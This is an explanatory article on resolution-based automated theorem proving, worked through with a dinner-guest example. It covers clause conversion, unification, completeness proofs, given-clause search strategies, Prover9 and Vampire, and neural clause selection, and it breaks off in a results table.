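# Resolution theorem proving as a check on language-model reasoning

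## How resolution refutation works

Resolution is a rule of inference that lets a computer prove theorems. To prove a claim from some premises, a program adds the negation of the claim to the premises, rewrites all the statements in a uniform format, and combines them two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. John Alan Robinson introduced the rule in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965). It remains part of the core of Vampire, one of the most successful theorem provers, which Šinkarovs and Rawson (2026) describe. More recently, researchers have used such programs to check the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model can write a convincing argument that contains an invalid step, but a prover reports a conclusion as proved only when it follows from the premises by fixed rules.

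Suppose every guest at a dinner ordered fish or soup, and nobody who ordered fish was ill. Ana was a guest, and she was ill. The claim to prove is that Ana ordered soup. Most people see within seconds that this follows, because Ana's illness rules out fish and leaves only soup. A computer has to reach the same conclusion without knowing anything about dinners or illness.

### Statements and entailment

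Resolution uses the formal language of first-order logic. Its simplest statements apply a *predicate*, a symbol for a property or relation, to named things. For example, Ill(ana) means Ana was ill, and Served(ben, ana) means Ben served Ana. *Variables* such as x and y stand for things without naming them. The *quantifier* ∀x means "for every x", and ∃x means "there is at least one x such that". The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", where "or" allows both sides to be true. *Functions* form names from other names, so mother(ana) is a name for Ana's mother.

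In this notation the argument runs:

- Every guest ordered fish or soup: ∀x (Guest(x) → (Fish(x) ∨ Soup(x)))
- Nobody who ordered fish was ill: ¬∃x (Fish(x) ∧ Ill(x))
- Ana was a guest: Guest(ana)
- Ana was ill: Ill(ana)
- Claim, Ana ordered soup: Soup(ana)

An if–then statement is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. Sutcliffe, in the course notes *Automated Theorem Proving*, compares it to a politician's promise to reduce taxes if elected. The politician has lied only if they win and then leave taxes alone.

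The premises *entail* the claim when the claim is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. A situation specifies a collection of things, which of them each name refers to, and which of them each predicate holds of. The English meanings of the words play no part. Sutcliffe shows this with the argument that all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. If "man" applies to cars, "mortal" applies to expensive things, and "Socrates" names a Corvette, the premises are still true and so is the conclusion. The same premises do not entail "Socrates has a beard", even though it was true of the historical Socrates, because it is false in some situations where the premises are true.

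No program can apply this definition directly, since there are infinitely many situations to check. Provers therefore test whether the premises and the negation of the claim contradict each other. Any situation that makes all of these statements true is one where the premises are true and the claim is false, so the premises entail the claim exactly when no such situation exists. Davis and Putnam, in *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory* (1960), had already built a proof procedure on this equivalence. Logicians call a set of statements *satisfiable* if some situation makes them all true, and *unsatisfiable* otherwise. Because premises that contradict each other entail every claim, Sutcliffe advises checking that the premises are satisfiable on their own.

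For the dinner, then, the task is to show that the four premises cannot all be true together with ¬Soup(ana).

### Turning formulas into clauses

Resolution works only on statements written as clauses. A *clause* is a set of literals joined by "or", and a *literal* is a simple statement, such as Ill(ana), or the negation of one. The order and repetition of literals in a clause don't matter, and the clause is read as holding for every value of its variables.

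Converting a formula into clauses takes four main steps, and the sentence "everyone who tried every dish was ill" needs all of them:

∀x (∀y (Dish(y) → Tried(x, y)) → Ill(x))

The program begins by removing the implications. A → B is true in the same cases as ¬A ∨ B, so it replaces both arrows:

∀x (¬∀y (¬Dish(y) ∨ Tried(x, y)) ∨ Ill(x))

Next it pushes negations inward until each stands directly in front of a predicate. ¬(A ∧ B) becomes ¬A ∨ ¬B, ¬(A ∨ B) becomes ¬A ∧ ¬B, and two negations in a row cancel. A negation that moves past a quantifier flips it, since "not everything is so" amounts to "something is not so":

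∀x (∃y (Dish(y) ∧ ¬Tried(x, y)) ∨ Ill(x))

This means that for each person, either there was a dish the person did not try, or the person was ill. "Every dish" in the original sentence has become "some dish", which is easy to miss when doing this by hand.

The clause format has no room for "there is", so the third step gives the thing a name. A single name will not do here, because the untried dish may differ from one person to the next. The name has to depend on x. Write it as d(x), "a dish that x did not try". The new symbol d is a *Skolem function*, after the logician Thoralf Skolem. Every variable that remains is now universal, and the program can drop the ∀ as understood:

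(Dish(d(x)) ∧ ¬Tried(x, d(x))) ∨ Ill(x)

Davis and Putnam's general rule applies to a formula with all its quantifiers at the front. The new function takes as arguments all the "for every" variables to the left of the "there is". If there are none, a plain new name is enough. For example, "There was one dish that nobody tried" has its "there is" in front, so it yields Dish(c) and ¬Tried(x, c), where c is the same dish for everybody.

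The last step distributes "or" over "and", so that (A ∧ B) ∨ C becomes (A ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ C), and then cuts the formula at each "and". Two clauses result:

Dish(d(x)) ∨ Ill(x)

¬Tried(x, d(x)) ∨ Ill(x)

Many versions of the procedure, including Sutcliffe's, also move all quantifiers to the front before the Skolem step and rename variables that share a letter. The program can convert each premise to clause form separately. Davis and Putnam thought this a great practical advantage because it works even for a list of thousands of formulas.

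Removing implications, moving negations and distributing "or" all produce an equivalent formula, one that is true in exactly the same situations. Introducing a Skolem function preserves only satisfiability, which means that some situation makes the new formula true exactly when some situation makes the original true. For example, "someone was ill", ∃x Ill(x), becomes Ill(c). If Ben was ill and c names Ana, who was well, the original is true and its replacement is false. But whenever ∃x Ill(x) is true, c can be chosen to name someone who was ill, which makes Ill(c) true as well. Conversely, Ill(c) implies that someone was ill. The argument for a Skolem function of x is the same, except that one has to pick a suitable thing for every value of x at once, and Davis and Putnam remark in a footnote that this tacitly uses the axiom of choice. The clauses are therefore contradictory exactly when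 the original formulas are, which is sufficient for a refutation.

Because conversion does not preserve equivalence, the program must follow two rules. The name it introduces must be new, since writing Ill(ana) for "someone was ill" would add a fact about Ana. It must also negate the claim before converting it. Suppose the premise is Ill(ana) and the claim is that someone was ill. If the program negates the claim first, it gets the clause ¬Ill(x), which contradicts the premise. If it converts the claim first and then negates it, it gets ¬Ill(c), which is compatible with Ill(ana) because c may be somebody else. The program then finds no proof, even though the claim follows from the premise.

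The dinner premises are simpler. The premise about guests becomes ¬Guest(x) ∨ Fish(x) ∨ Soup(x). The premise about fish and illness, ¬∃x (Fish(x) ∧ Ill(x)), becomes ∀x ¬(Fish(x) ∧ Ill(x)) and then ¬Fish(x) ∨ ¬Ill(x). The two facts about Ana are already clauses.

### The resolution rule

For clauses without variables, the resolution rule infers C ∨ D from A ∨ C and ¬A ∨ D, where C and D stand for whatever other literals the two clauses contain. The new clause is called their *resolvent*. If both original clauses are true, the resolvent must be true as well. When A is true, ¬A is false, so something in D must be true. When A is false, something in C must be true.

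C and D may both have no literals, in which case the rule derives the *empty clause* from A and ¬A. A clause is true when at least one of its literals is true, so the empty clause is always false. Deriving it shows that the starting clauses contradict one another. A derivation that ends in the empty clause is called a *refutation*.

When clauses contain variables, the two literals seldom match as they stand. For example, Soup(x) and ¬Soup(ana) become exact opposites only after ana replaces x. *Unification* is the search for the most general substitution that makes two expressions identical, meaning that any other substitution that does so is equivalent to this one followed by a further substitution. Šinkarovs and Rawson give the example of the clauses P(x, f(y)) ∨ Q(y) and ¬P(c, z) ∨ ¬R(z), where c is a constant. Replacing x with c and z with f(y) turns both P-expressions into P(c, f(y)),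 and the resolvent is Q(y) ∨ ¬R(f(y)). Replacing y with c as well would also make the expressions match, but the resolvent would then be Q(c) ∨ ¬R(f(c)), a special case of the first. The full rule takes L ∨ C and ¬L′ ∨ D, finds the most general unifier σ of L and L′, and infers σ(C ∨ D), the remaining literals with σ applied to them.

Robinson gave an algorithm for finding σ:

1. Read the two expressions from the left until they first differ, and take the part of each that begins at that point.
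2. If one of these parts is a variable, and the variable does not occur inside the other part, substitute the other part for the variable everywhere and go back to the start.
3. Otherwise stop: the expressions do not unify.

Each round eliminates one variable, so the process always ends. It fails if it has to match two different constants, such as ana and ben, or a variable with an expression that contains it, such as y with t(y). Programmers call the test for the second case the occurs check, and leaving it out can produce false proofs. Suppose the premise is that everybody thanked somebody, with the clause Thanked(x, t(x)), and the claim is that somebody thanked themselves, with the negated clause ¬Thanked(y, y). Matching the first arguments replaces x with y, which leaves t(y) to match with y. The check correctly stops the match there, because everyone may have thanked someone else. A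 program without the check would reach the empty clause. Sutcliffe notes that most implementations of Prolog, a programming language built on a restricted form of resolution, omit it.

Before resolving two clauses, the program renames their variables so that they have none in common. Each clause has its own implicit "for every x", so an x in one clause is unrelated to an x in another. For example, P(x) and ¬P(f(x)) contradict each other, because if P holds of everything, it holds of f(x) too. But x does not unify with f(x), so the program cannot resolve the clauses as written. Once the second clause is renamed to ¬P(f(y)), substituting f(y) for x lets the two clauses resolve to the empty clause.

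A further rule is necessary, and the following pair of clauses shows why:

P(x) ∨ P(y)

¬P(u) ∨ ¬P(v)

The clauses P(x) ∨ P(y) and ¬P(u) ∨ ¬P(v) contradict each other. Because x and y range over everything, they may stand for the same thing, so the first clause entails that P holds of everything. By the same reasoning, the second entails that P holds of nothing. Yet resolution can't refute the pair if each step removes only one literal from each clause. Unifying P(x) with P(u) leaves P(y) ∨ ¬P(v), which again has two literals with different variables. Resolving any two such clauses gives another, since each loses one literal and keeps one, so the process can go on forever without reaching the empty clause.

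*Factoring* solves this problem by unifying two literals within one clause and merging them. From L ∨ L′ ∨ C, where σ is the most general unifier of L and L′, it yields σ(L ∨ C). Here it turns P(x) ∨ P(y) into P(x) and ¬P(u) ∨ ¬P(v) into ¬P(u), and a single resolution step then yields the empty clause. Robinson's version of the resolution rule includes factoring, because it lets several literals in each clause unify at once. Šinkarovs and Rawson list resolution and factoring as separate rules in their account of Vampire.

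A single application of the rule can involve a lot of symbol matching, and Robinson intended this. Older systems of logic kept each step small enough for a person to grasp at a glance. Robinson argued that an inference principle for a machine only has to be sound and to have an algorithm that can check whether a given step applies it correctly.

### The dinner argument in full

Here are the clauses for the dinner, followed by the resolvents that lead to the empty clause.

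| No. | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬Guest(x) ∨ Fish(x) ∨ Soup(x) | premise |
| 2 | ¬Fish(y) ∨ ¬Ill(y) | premise, variable renamed |
| 3 | Guest(ana) | premise |
| 4 | Ill(ana) | premise |
| 5 | ¬Soup(ana) | negated claim |
| 6 | ¬Guest(ana) ∨ Fish(ana) | 1 and 5, with ana for x |
| 7 | Fish(ana) | 6 and 3 |
| 8 | ¬Ill(ana) | 7 and 2, with ana for y |
| 9 | empty clause | 8 and 4 |

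The derivation is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that Ana did not order soup. Then, if she was a guest, she ordered fish (clause 6). She was a guest, so she ordered fish (7), and therefore she was not ill (8). This contradicts the fact that she was ill. Combining other clauses could also have led to the empty clause, sometimes in more steps, and much of the skill in building a prover lies in deciding how it chooses which clauses to combine.

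The procedure is short enough to implement in teaching code. Garrette's *First-order Resolution-based Theorem Prover*, a module of the Python library NLTK, negates the goal, introduces Skolem functions, splits the result into clauses with fresh variables, and tries to resolve pairs of clauses until it derives an empty clause.

Some logicians dislike the detour through negation. Miller, in *A Survey of the Proof-Theoretic Foundations of Logic Programming* (2021), calls the switch from proving to refuting unintuitive and unnecessary, and traces it mainly to the use of Skolem functions in early provers. In the dinner example one can avoid it: clauses 1 and 3 give Fish(ana) ∨ Soup(ana), clauses 2 and 4 give ¬Fish(ana), and together these give Soup(ana) without any appeal to clause 5. Sutcliffe observes that one can often rearrange a refutation into a direct proof in this way. Šinkarovs and Rawson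 automate the rearrangement for problems in which no clause has more than one unnegated literal. They replace the contradiction at the end of Vampire's proof by the claim itself, adjust the earlier steps to match, and pass the result to a separate proof checker. (Clause 1 has two unnegated literals, Fish and Soup, so the dinner falls outside their method.)

Miller's other complaint is more fundamental. The conversion to clauses is correct for classical logic, where every statement is either true or false, but not for intuitionistic logic, where a proof that something exists has to supply an instance. That rules the method out for some mathematical purposes, but it doesn't matter in an argument about what Ana ordered.

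### Soundness and refutation completeness

A procedure is *sound* if it never proves what does not follow. Any situation that makes two parent clauses true also makes their instances true, because the variables range over everything. The resolvent is then true as well, by the argument about A being true or false. Factoring is safe for a similar reason. A situation that made all the starting clauses true would therefore make every derived clause true. The empty clause cannot be true, so deriving it proves that the starting clauses are contradictory. The premises and the negated claim are then contradictory too, which means the premises entail the claim.

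Resolution is also *refutation-complete*, meaning that it can derive the empty clause from every contradictory set of clauses. It cannot derive every consequence directly. For example, Ill(ana) entails Ill(ana) ∨ Soup(ana), but resolution cannot derive the disjunction from Ill(ana) alone because there is no other clause to resolve it with. Negating the disjunction gives two clauses, ¬Ill(ana) and ¬Soup(ana), and resolving the first with Ill(ana) produces the empty clause in one step.

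The proof of completeness uses a theorem from Jacques Herbrand's 1930 doctoral thesis. A *ground* clause is one without variables, and a ground instance of a clause is the result of replacing its variables with variable-free terms. These terms are built from the constants and functions in the clauses, plus one arbitrary constant if the clauses contain none. In the dinner example, the only such term is ana. If the clauses also contained the function d, the terms would be ana, d(ana), d(d(ana)) and so on without end. *Herbrand's theorem* states that a finite set of clauses is contradictory if and only if some finite set of its ground instances is contradictory. It reduces a question about all possible situations to a question about finitely many variable-free statements.

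The theorem depends on the formulas being in clause format. Sutcliffe gives a counterexample for other formulas, which in the dinner example amounts to "Ana was ill" and "someone was not ill". Both can be true if there is a second person. But ana is the only name in the statements, and if Ana is the only thing that exists, they contradict each other. Skolem functions fix this by supplying a name, c, for the second person, so the statements become Ill(ana) and ¬Ill(c).

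The next part of the proof deals only with ground clauses. Finitely many ground clauses contain finitely many literals, and resolution introduces no new ones, so after some number of rounds it produces no new clauses. Suppose the empty clause has not appeared by then. Robinson shows how to construct a situation that makes all the clauses true. The construction goes through the simple statements one at a time and makes each one true unless that would falsify a clause, in which case it makes the statement false. It could first fail only at a statement A for which both choices falsify a clause. One of these clauses would contain ¬A, the other would contain A, and all their other literals would already be false. Their resolvent would therefore contain no true literals. Since resolution has already produced everything it can, this resolvent is among the clauses, and by assumption it is not empty.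 It would therefore have been false before the construction reached A, which contradicts A being the first failure. The construction therefore succeeds, so any contradictory set of ground clauses must yield the empty clause.

*Lifting* extends this result to clauses with variables. Robinson proves that any resolvent of ground instances of two clauses is an instance of a resolvent of the clauses themselves. This holds because the most general unifier substitutes only what the match requires. Factoring is also needed, because P(x) ∨ P(y) shrinks to the single literal P(ana) when x and y both become ana, and the general clause must be able to shrink in the same way. A refutation of ground instances therefore turns, step by step, into a derivation from the general clauses. The last clause of that derivation has the empty clause as an instance, so it must itself be empty, since substituting terms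 for variables never removes a clause's last literal.

Completeness guarantees that the search will find a proof if one exists, given unlimited time and memory. It does not limit how long the search takes, and if the claim does not follow, the search may never stop. No better procedure could remove that limitation, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every first-order statement whether it is provable (recounted in Robinson 2000, *Computational Logic*).

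### What changed in 1965

Herbrand's theorem suggests a proof procedure of its own. Generate ground instances in some fixed order, and every so often test whether those generated so far are contradictory. Paul Gilmore wrote a program of this kind for the IBM 704 computer, and Davis and Putnam improved on it in 1960. One of Gilmore's test formulas shows what the difficulty was. Negated and put into clauses, with s as shorthand for the Skolem term f(x, y), it reads:

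F(x, y)

¬F(y, s) ∨ ¬F(s, s) ∨ G(x, y)

¬F(y, s) ∨ ¬F(s, s) ∨ ¬G(x, s) ∨ ¬G(s, s)

Gilmore's program ran for 21 minutes on this example without a result, making only seven substitutions for x and y. Its test for contradiction expanded the formulas into a form whose size could grow exponentially. Davis and Putnam replaced the test with a much faster one and refuted the example by hand in under half an hour. They needed the first 25 substitutions, in the order they used, to reach a contradiction. Seven of these, including the last, are enough on their own, and the other eighteen were included only because they came earlier in the enumeration.

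Davis (2001) writes in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* that it was rather naive, in retrospect, to believe that the main thing missing was a faster test. Once that test ran efficiently, it became clear that the real obstacle was the useless instances. Dag Prawitz had proposed in 1960 to introduce terms only when they were needed to make literals match, but his procedure still expanded formulas into the same unwieldy form as Gilmore's. In 1963 Robinson reported a program that relied on its user to supply the right terms in advance.

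Resolution computes those terms by unification as it goes and needs no separate test for contradiction. It refutes Gilmore's example in six steps. F(x, y) holds for every pair, so resolving against it removes the four ¬F literals one by one, leaving G(x, y) and ¬G(x, s) ∨ ¬G(s, s). Two more steps against G(x, y) give the empty clause. Each step handles a family of ground instances at once. Robinson also constructed a pair of one-literal clauses that a single resolution step refutes, although the terms involved are nested five functions deep. A procedure that generated every term down to that depth would produce far more instances than any computer could examine.

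The resolution rule does not specify which clauses to combine. Davis recounts that researchers soon found that bare resolution could easily produce many thousands of clauses without reaching a proof, and they began studying the order in which a program should carry out its resolutions.

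## How provers search for complementary clauses

The resolution rule allows far more steps than a proof needs. The dinner argument starts from five clauses, the last of which is the negated claim:

1. ¬Guest(x) ∨ Fish(x) ∨ Soup(x)
2. ¬Fish(y) ∨ ¬Ill(y)
3. Guest(ana)
4. Ill(ana)
5. ¬Soup(ana)

Suppose a program resolves every pair of clauses it can, adds the results to the list, and repeats. Five clauses form ten pairs, and four of these pairs resolve. They give ¬Guest(x) ∨ Soup(x) ∨ ¬Ill(x), Fish(ana) ∨ Soup(ana), ¬Guest(ana) ∨ Fish(ana) and ¬Fish(ana). The list now has nine clauses and 26 untried pairs. Ten of those pairs resolve, but they yield only six new clauses because the program derives some of them twice. The third round has 69 untried pairs. Ten of them resolve, and three of those give the empty clause. By then the program has made 24 resolution steps, although four are enough for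 a refutation.

Irrelevant premises make this much worse. If the premises also state that 99 other people were guests and were ill, the first round takes 202 steps and the second 505, nearly all of them about people other than Ana. Clauses with more literals multiply even faster. In *Automated Theorem Proving*, Sutcliffe resolves another set of five short clauses by hand and gets nine resolvents in the first round, 45 in the second and "lots and lots" in the third. The total typically grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

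### The given-clause algorithm

Most resolution provers control this growth by working on one clause at a time. The method comes from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, where researchers built the prover Otter. It divides the clauses into a waiting set and a processed set, which many papers call "passive" and "active":

1. Put all the starting clauses in the waiting set. The processed set is empty.
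2. Choose a waiting clause, the *given clause*, and move it to the processed set.
3. Make every permitted inference from the given clause, alone or together with a processed clause.
4. If the empty clause is among the results, stop with a refutation. Otherwise discard redundant results and add the rest to the waiting set.
5. Go back to step 2. If the waiting set is empty, stop without a refutation.

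At the start of each cycle, the program has already made all the inferences among the processed clauses, so it never repeats one. If it stops at step 5, the clauses are *saturated*, which means that every permitted inference gives only clauses that are already present or redundant.

The important decision is which clause to choose in step 2. A perfect rule would choose only clauses that end up in the proof, but Suda (2025) points out in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* that computing such a rule must be intractable, since it would practically eliminate the search. Provers instead use two measures that are quick to compute: *age*, which is how long a clause has been in the list, and *weight*, which is how many symbols it has. The prover keeps the waiting clauses in two queues, one sorted oldest first and the other lightest first, and alternates between them in a fixed ratio.

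Here is the dinner search when the program always takes the lightest waiting clause, and the oldest if several are equally light.

| Given clause | Resolvents with processed clauses |
|---|---|
| Guest(ana) | none |
| Ill(ana) | none |
| ¬Soup(ana) | none |
| ¬Fish(y) ∨ ¬Ill(y) | ¬Fish(ana) |
| ¬Fish(ana) | none |
| ¬Guest(x) ∨ Fish(x) ∨ Soup(x) | ¬Guest(x) ∨ Soup(x) ∨ ¬Ill(x); Fish(ana) ∨ Soup(ana); ¬Guest(ana) ∨ Fish(ana); ¬Guest(ana) ∨ Soup(ana) |
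| Fish(ana) ∨ Soup(ana) | Soup(ana) ∨ ¬Ill(ana); Fish(ana); Soup(ana) |
| Fish(ana) | ¬Ill(ana); empty clause |

This takes ten resolution steps instead of 24.

A prover that always selects the newest clause may follow one endless line of inferences and never return to the clauses it needs. Completeness requires the search to be *fair*. *Combining Instance Generation and Resolution*, by Lynch and McGregor, defines a fair search as one that never ignores an inference forever. Taking a clause from the age queue at regular intervals ensures this, because only finitely many clauses are older than any given one.

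### Deleting clauses and finding partners

Much of a prover's speed comes from discarding clauses. It can discard any clause that contains both a literal and its negation, since such a clause is always true. It can also discard a starting clause with a literal that no other clause can cancel. For example, if one premise is that everyone who was ill phoned a doctor, and no clause contains ¬Phoned, that premise cannot contribute to a refutation.

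The most important test is *subsumption*. A clause C subsumes a clause D if some substitution turns every literal of C into a literal of D. C is then at least as informative as D, so the prover can delete D. In the table, Fish(ana) subsumes both Fish(ana) ∨ Soup(ana) and ¬Guest(ana) ∨ Fish(ana). The prover first checks whether an existing clause subsumes the new one, then whether the new one subsumes any existing clauses.

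Under this definition, P(x) ∨ P(y) subsumes P(z), because replacing both x and y with z turns each literal into P(z). But factoring derives P(z) from P(x) ∨ P(y), and some refutations depend on that step. A prover that deleted the shorter clause would undo its own factoring and lose completeness. Sutcliffe therefore also requires that the subsuming clause have no more literals than the clause it subsumes.

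The prover must also quickly find *complementary clauses*, which contain a literal complementary to one in the given clause. Trying to unify the given clause with every processed clause would be slow, since Vampire can generate thousands to millions of clauses within seconds. Provers therefore keep an index of literals, often in a tree that stores each literal as a path of symbols, read from left to right, so that literals with the same beginning share a branch. To find candidates for ¬Served(ben, x), the prover goes to the branch for unnegated Served, follows the branches for ben and for variables, and collects everything below them. It skips literals about Fish and Served(ana, y). Simple versions of the tree do not record whether two variables are the same, so the prover still has to run unification on the candidates. Provers use similar indexes to find candidates for subsumption.

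### Restricting the search

The algorithm does not specify which inferences to permit. Unrestricted resolution is refutation-complete, but it allows many derivations of the same result. A strategy that forbids some of them reduces the search, but the proof is often longer, and the strategy may rule out every derivation of the result.

**Unit preference** selects clauses with a single literal, called *unit clauses*, before all others, but doesn't forbid any steps. Resolving with a unit clause usually gives a result one literal shorter than the other parent, which brings the search closer to the empty clause. A strict preference can be unfair, because the prover may keep deriving unit clauses and postpone longer ones forever. For example, from the premises that Ana was ill and that the mother of anyone ill was ill, it can derive Ill(mother(ana)), Ill(mother(mother(ana))) and so on without end.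 The search remains complete if the prover also selects the oldest clause from time to time. *Unit resolution* is a stricter rule that requires every step to have a unit clause as a parent, and it is incomplete in general.

**Set of support** directs the search toward the claim. The user places some of the starting clauses, typically those from the negated claim, in a set. Every resolvent joins the set, and the prover may not resolve two clauses that are both outside it. If the set starts with only ¬Soup(ana), the dinner search has one possible first step, which gives ¬Guest(ana) ∨ Fish(ana). Resolving round by round then takes four rounds instead of three, but eight steps instead of 24. Adding the 99 other guests doesn't change the number of steps, because no clause about them resolves with a clause in the set.

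The strategy is complete as long as the clauses outside the set are satisfiable. Otherwise, the contradiction may lie entirely among those clauses, which the prover may not combine with each other. For example, suppose the premises are Ill(ana) and ¬Ill(ana), and the claim is Guest(ben). The premises entail the claim, because contradictory premises entail everything, but the search stops at once because ¬Guest(ben) has nothing to resolve with. A user who is unsure whether the premises are consistent can instead put all the clauses that have only negated literals in the set. Every remaining clause then has an unnegated literal, so they are all satisfied when every simple statement is true.

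**Linear resolution** builds the proof as a single chain. Each step resolves the clause from the previous step with either a starting clause or an earlier clause in the chain. Several researchers developed it independently around 1970. It is complete, but the prover has to begin with a suitable clause and backtrack when a choice does not lead to a contradiction.

**Input resolution** drops the option of using earlier clauses in the chain, so every step must use a starting clause. These four clauses show that it is incomplete:

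P ∨ Q

P ∨ ¬Q

¬P ∨ Q

¬P ∨ ¬Q

The clauses P ∨ Q, P ∨ ¬Q, ¬P ∨ Q and ¬P ∨ ¬Q contradict each other. If P is true, the clauses with ¬P require both Q and ¬Q, and if P is false, the clauses with P do. Input resolution, in which every step must use a starting clause, cannot refute them. The last step of any refutation must resolve two unit clauses, such as P and ¬P, since any further literal would remain in the result, and every starting clause here has two literals. Linear resolution can refute them because it can also reuse earlier results. It resolves P ∨ Q with P ∨ ¬Q to get P, then uses ¬P ∨ Q to get Q and ¬P ∨ ¬Q to get ¬P, which resolves with the earlier P to give the empty clause. Unit resolution cannot start, because every step needs a unit clause and there are none.

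Input resolution and unit resolution are both complete for *Horn clauses*, which have at most one unnegated literal. A Horn clause with exactly one unnegated literal is a fact or a simple rule. For example, ¬Guest(x) ∨ ¬Vegan(x) ∨ Soup(x) means that every vegan guest ordered soup. Clause 1 of the dinner example is not Horn, but it becomes Horn if we replace ¬Soup(x) with NoSoup(x) throughout. Clause 1 then means that guests who did not order soup ordered fish, and clause 5 becomes the fact NoSoup(ana).

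**SLD resolution** is the form of input resolution behind Prolog. It begins with a clause that has only negated literals, the *goal*, and resolves one chosen literal of the goal with the unnegated literal of a fact or rule. In the renamed dinner the goal is ¬Fish(y) ∨ ¬Ill(y), and the steps are:

- ¬Guest(y) ∨ ¬NoSoup(y) ∨ ¬Ill(y), by the rule about guests
- ¬NoSoup(ana) ∨ ¬Ill(ana), by Guest(ana)
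- ¬Ill(ana), by NoSoup(ana)
- empty clause, by Ill(ana)

The prover can work on any literal in the goal and never has to reconsider that choice, because it must eventually remove them all. It may, however, have to go back and try a different fact or rule. Miller recounts that Robert Kowalski described Prolog's behaviour as linear resolution in 1974, and that Krzysztof Apt and Maarten van Emden named SLD resolution in 1982 and proved it complete for Horn clauses.

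Prolog itself lacks that completeness. It always works on the leftmost literal, tries the rules in the order the programmer wrote them, and follows each line of inference to its end before trying another. Suppose a program contains the rule "x was ill if y was ill and x shared a plate with y", followed by the fact that Ana was ill. When asked whether Ana was ill, Prolog applies the rule and has to find some y who was ill, so it applies the rule again, and so on without end. If the fact came first, Prolog would answer immediately.

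**Ordered resolution** fixes an ordering of literals and permits resolution only on a literal that is maximal in its clause, meaning no other literal in the clause is larger. Suppose Guest literals are the largest, followed by Fish, Soup and Ill literals. Clause 1 can then resolve only on ¬Guest(x), and clause 2 only on ¬Fish(y). The entire dinner search takes four forced steps, which give Fish(ana) ∨ Soup(ana), Soup(ana) ∨ ¬Ill(ana), ¬Ill(ana) and the empty clause. Unordered resolution can remove the same literals in many sequences, of which the ordering allows only one.

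Lynch and McGregor explain that ordering also helps because it tends to produce smaller literals. For example, given the rule ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(x)) and the fact P(a), a prover without an ordering derives P(f(a)), P(f(f(a))) and so on forever. If P(f(x)) is larger than ¬P(x), the fact cannot resolve with the rule, and the search stops. A goal such as ¬P(f(f(a))) can still resolve with P(f(x)), which reduces it to ¬P(f(a)), then ¬P(a), and then the empty clause.

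Variables complicate the comparison, because which of two literals is larger may depend on what later replaces a variable. Provers use orderings that no substitution can reverse, and if neither literal is definitely larger, they allow resolution on either. A common choice is the Knuth–Bendix ordering, which compares literals by the total weight of their symbols and breaks ties by ranking the symbols. A prover can also *select* a negated literal in a clause and resolve the clause only on that literal. Ordered resolution with factoring is refutation-complete with or without this kind of selection.

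Combining two complete strategies can make the search incomplete. In the dinner example, set of support requires the first step to use ¬Soup(ana), which can resolve only with clause 1. But the ordering above allows clause 1 to resolve only on ¬Guest(x). No step is possible, so the program would report that it had run out of inferences even though the claim follows.

Users often accept incompleteness in return for speed. Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, searched Vampire's options for five configurations that together solve many problems in short runs. None of the five used a complete selection rule. The best solved 9,265 of 15,500 problems, compared with 8,574 for the default configuration.

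### Prover9 and Vampire

Prover9, which William McCune wrote as the successor to Otter, and Vampire both use the given-clause algorithm. Development of Prover9 has practically stopped, while Vampire's continues. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vampire proved more problems than any other system in every division of the 2024 world championship for theorem provers.

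Both provers have special rules for equality. Plain resolution treats "=" as a predicate like any other, so the user has to add axioms that everything equals itself, that equality works in both directions, and that equals can replace each other inside every function and predicate. Sutcliffe gives a small arithmetic example that takes 12 steps with these axioms but five with *paramodulation*, which makes the replacement a rule of inference. From brother(ana) = ben and Ill(brother(ana)), it infers Ill(ben) directly. On its own, paramodulation produces every equal variant of a clause, useful or not. *Superposition*, the basis of Vampire, limits this by using an ordering so that it never replaces a term with a larger one.

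Vampire can run a single configuration, but Bártek and colleagues recommend a *portfolio* instead, which tries many configurations in turn and gives each a share of the time. When one succeeds, Vampire prints a proof and a status. "Theorem" means that the premises and the negated claim contradict each other. "ContradictoryAxioms" means that the premises alone are contradictory, so the same proof would work for any claim.

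The Equational Theories Project tested both provers on a large scale. Its participants settled all 22,028,942 possible implications between 4,694 simple algebraic laws. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that either prover may find a proof with the premises in one order and fail with them in another. Changing the order can change which clause the prover selects first, and therefore what it derives before it runs out of time or memory. The completeness theorem assumes that both are unlimited, so it doesn't rule out these failures. Vampire has an option that puts the input into a standard order. For Prover9, the project recommends writing a script that tries several orders.

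Prover9 also discards clauses that are too heavy, and it drops most new clauses once its waiting list reaches a limit, which is 20,000 by default. Lower limits often speed up the search but can remove clauses that a proof needs. In one case, Prover9 took several hours to find a proof, then 0.2 seconds after the participants tuned its settings. Vampire found that proof only after its developers supplied a configuration modelled on the Prover9 settings, and it then took three seconds. Vampire can also find a proof sooner with a shorter time limit, partly because its portfolio moves on to the right configuration earlier.

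### Neural networks that choose the next clause

Clause selection matters so much that researchers have trained neural networks to do it. Suda built one such system into Vampire. Its first network takes the starting clauses as a graph of connected symbols and computes a list of numbers for each symbol and clause. It ignores the names of the symbols, because the same name can mean different things in different problems. During the search, two smaller networks compute numbers for each new clause, one from its parent clauses and the other from the terms it contains. These two networks generalise age and weight, since age roughly measures the length of a clause's derivation and weight the size of its terms. A final network turns the results into a single score for the clause, which stays the same for the rest of the search.

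Training uses only successful proofs. For each moment at which Vampire selected a clause, the program records which clauses were waiting and which of them ended up in the proof. If s(C) is the score of clause C, training treats

e^s(C) / Σ e^s(D)

as the probability of choosing C, where the sum runs over all waiting clauses D. It then adjusts the network to make the clauses from the proof more likely. The improved network guides the next round of proof attempts, and these supply new training data. With about ten seconds per problem, the trained system solved 20% more previously unseen problems than Vampire's default configuration.

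Chvalovský and colleagues tested the method on TPTP, the standard problem library for provers, and on three collections of problems from the libraries of proof assistants. A *proof assistant* is a program in which people write proofs that it checks step by step. Each collection had its own network and a limit of about 12 seconds per problem. On TPTP, where they set no problems aside for testing, the number solved rose from 8,511 to 10,864 out of 15,500. The other three had separate test sets of 5,000 problems each:

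| Collection | Solved by default configuration | Solved with trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Mizar40 | 1,543 | 3,101 |
| Isabelle | 2,178 | 2,715 |
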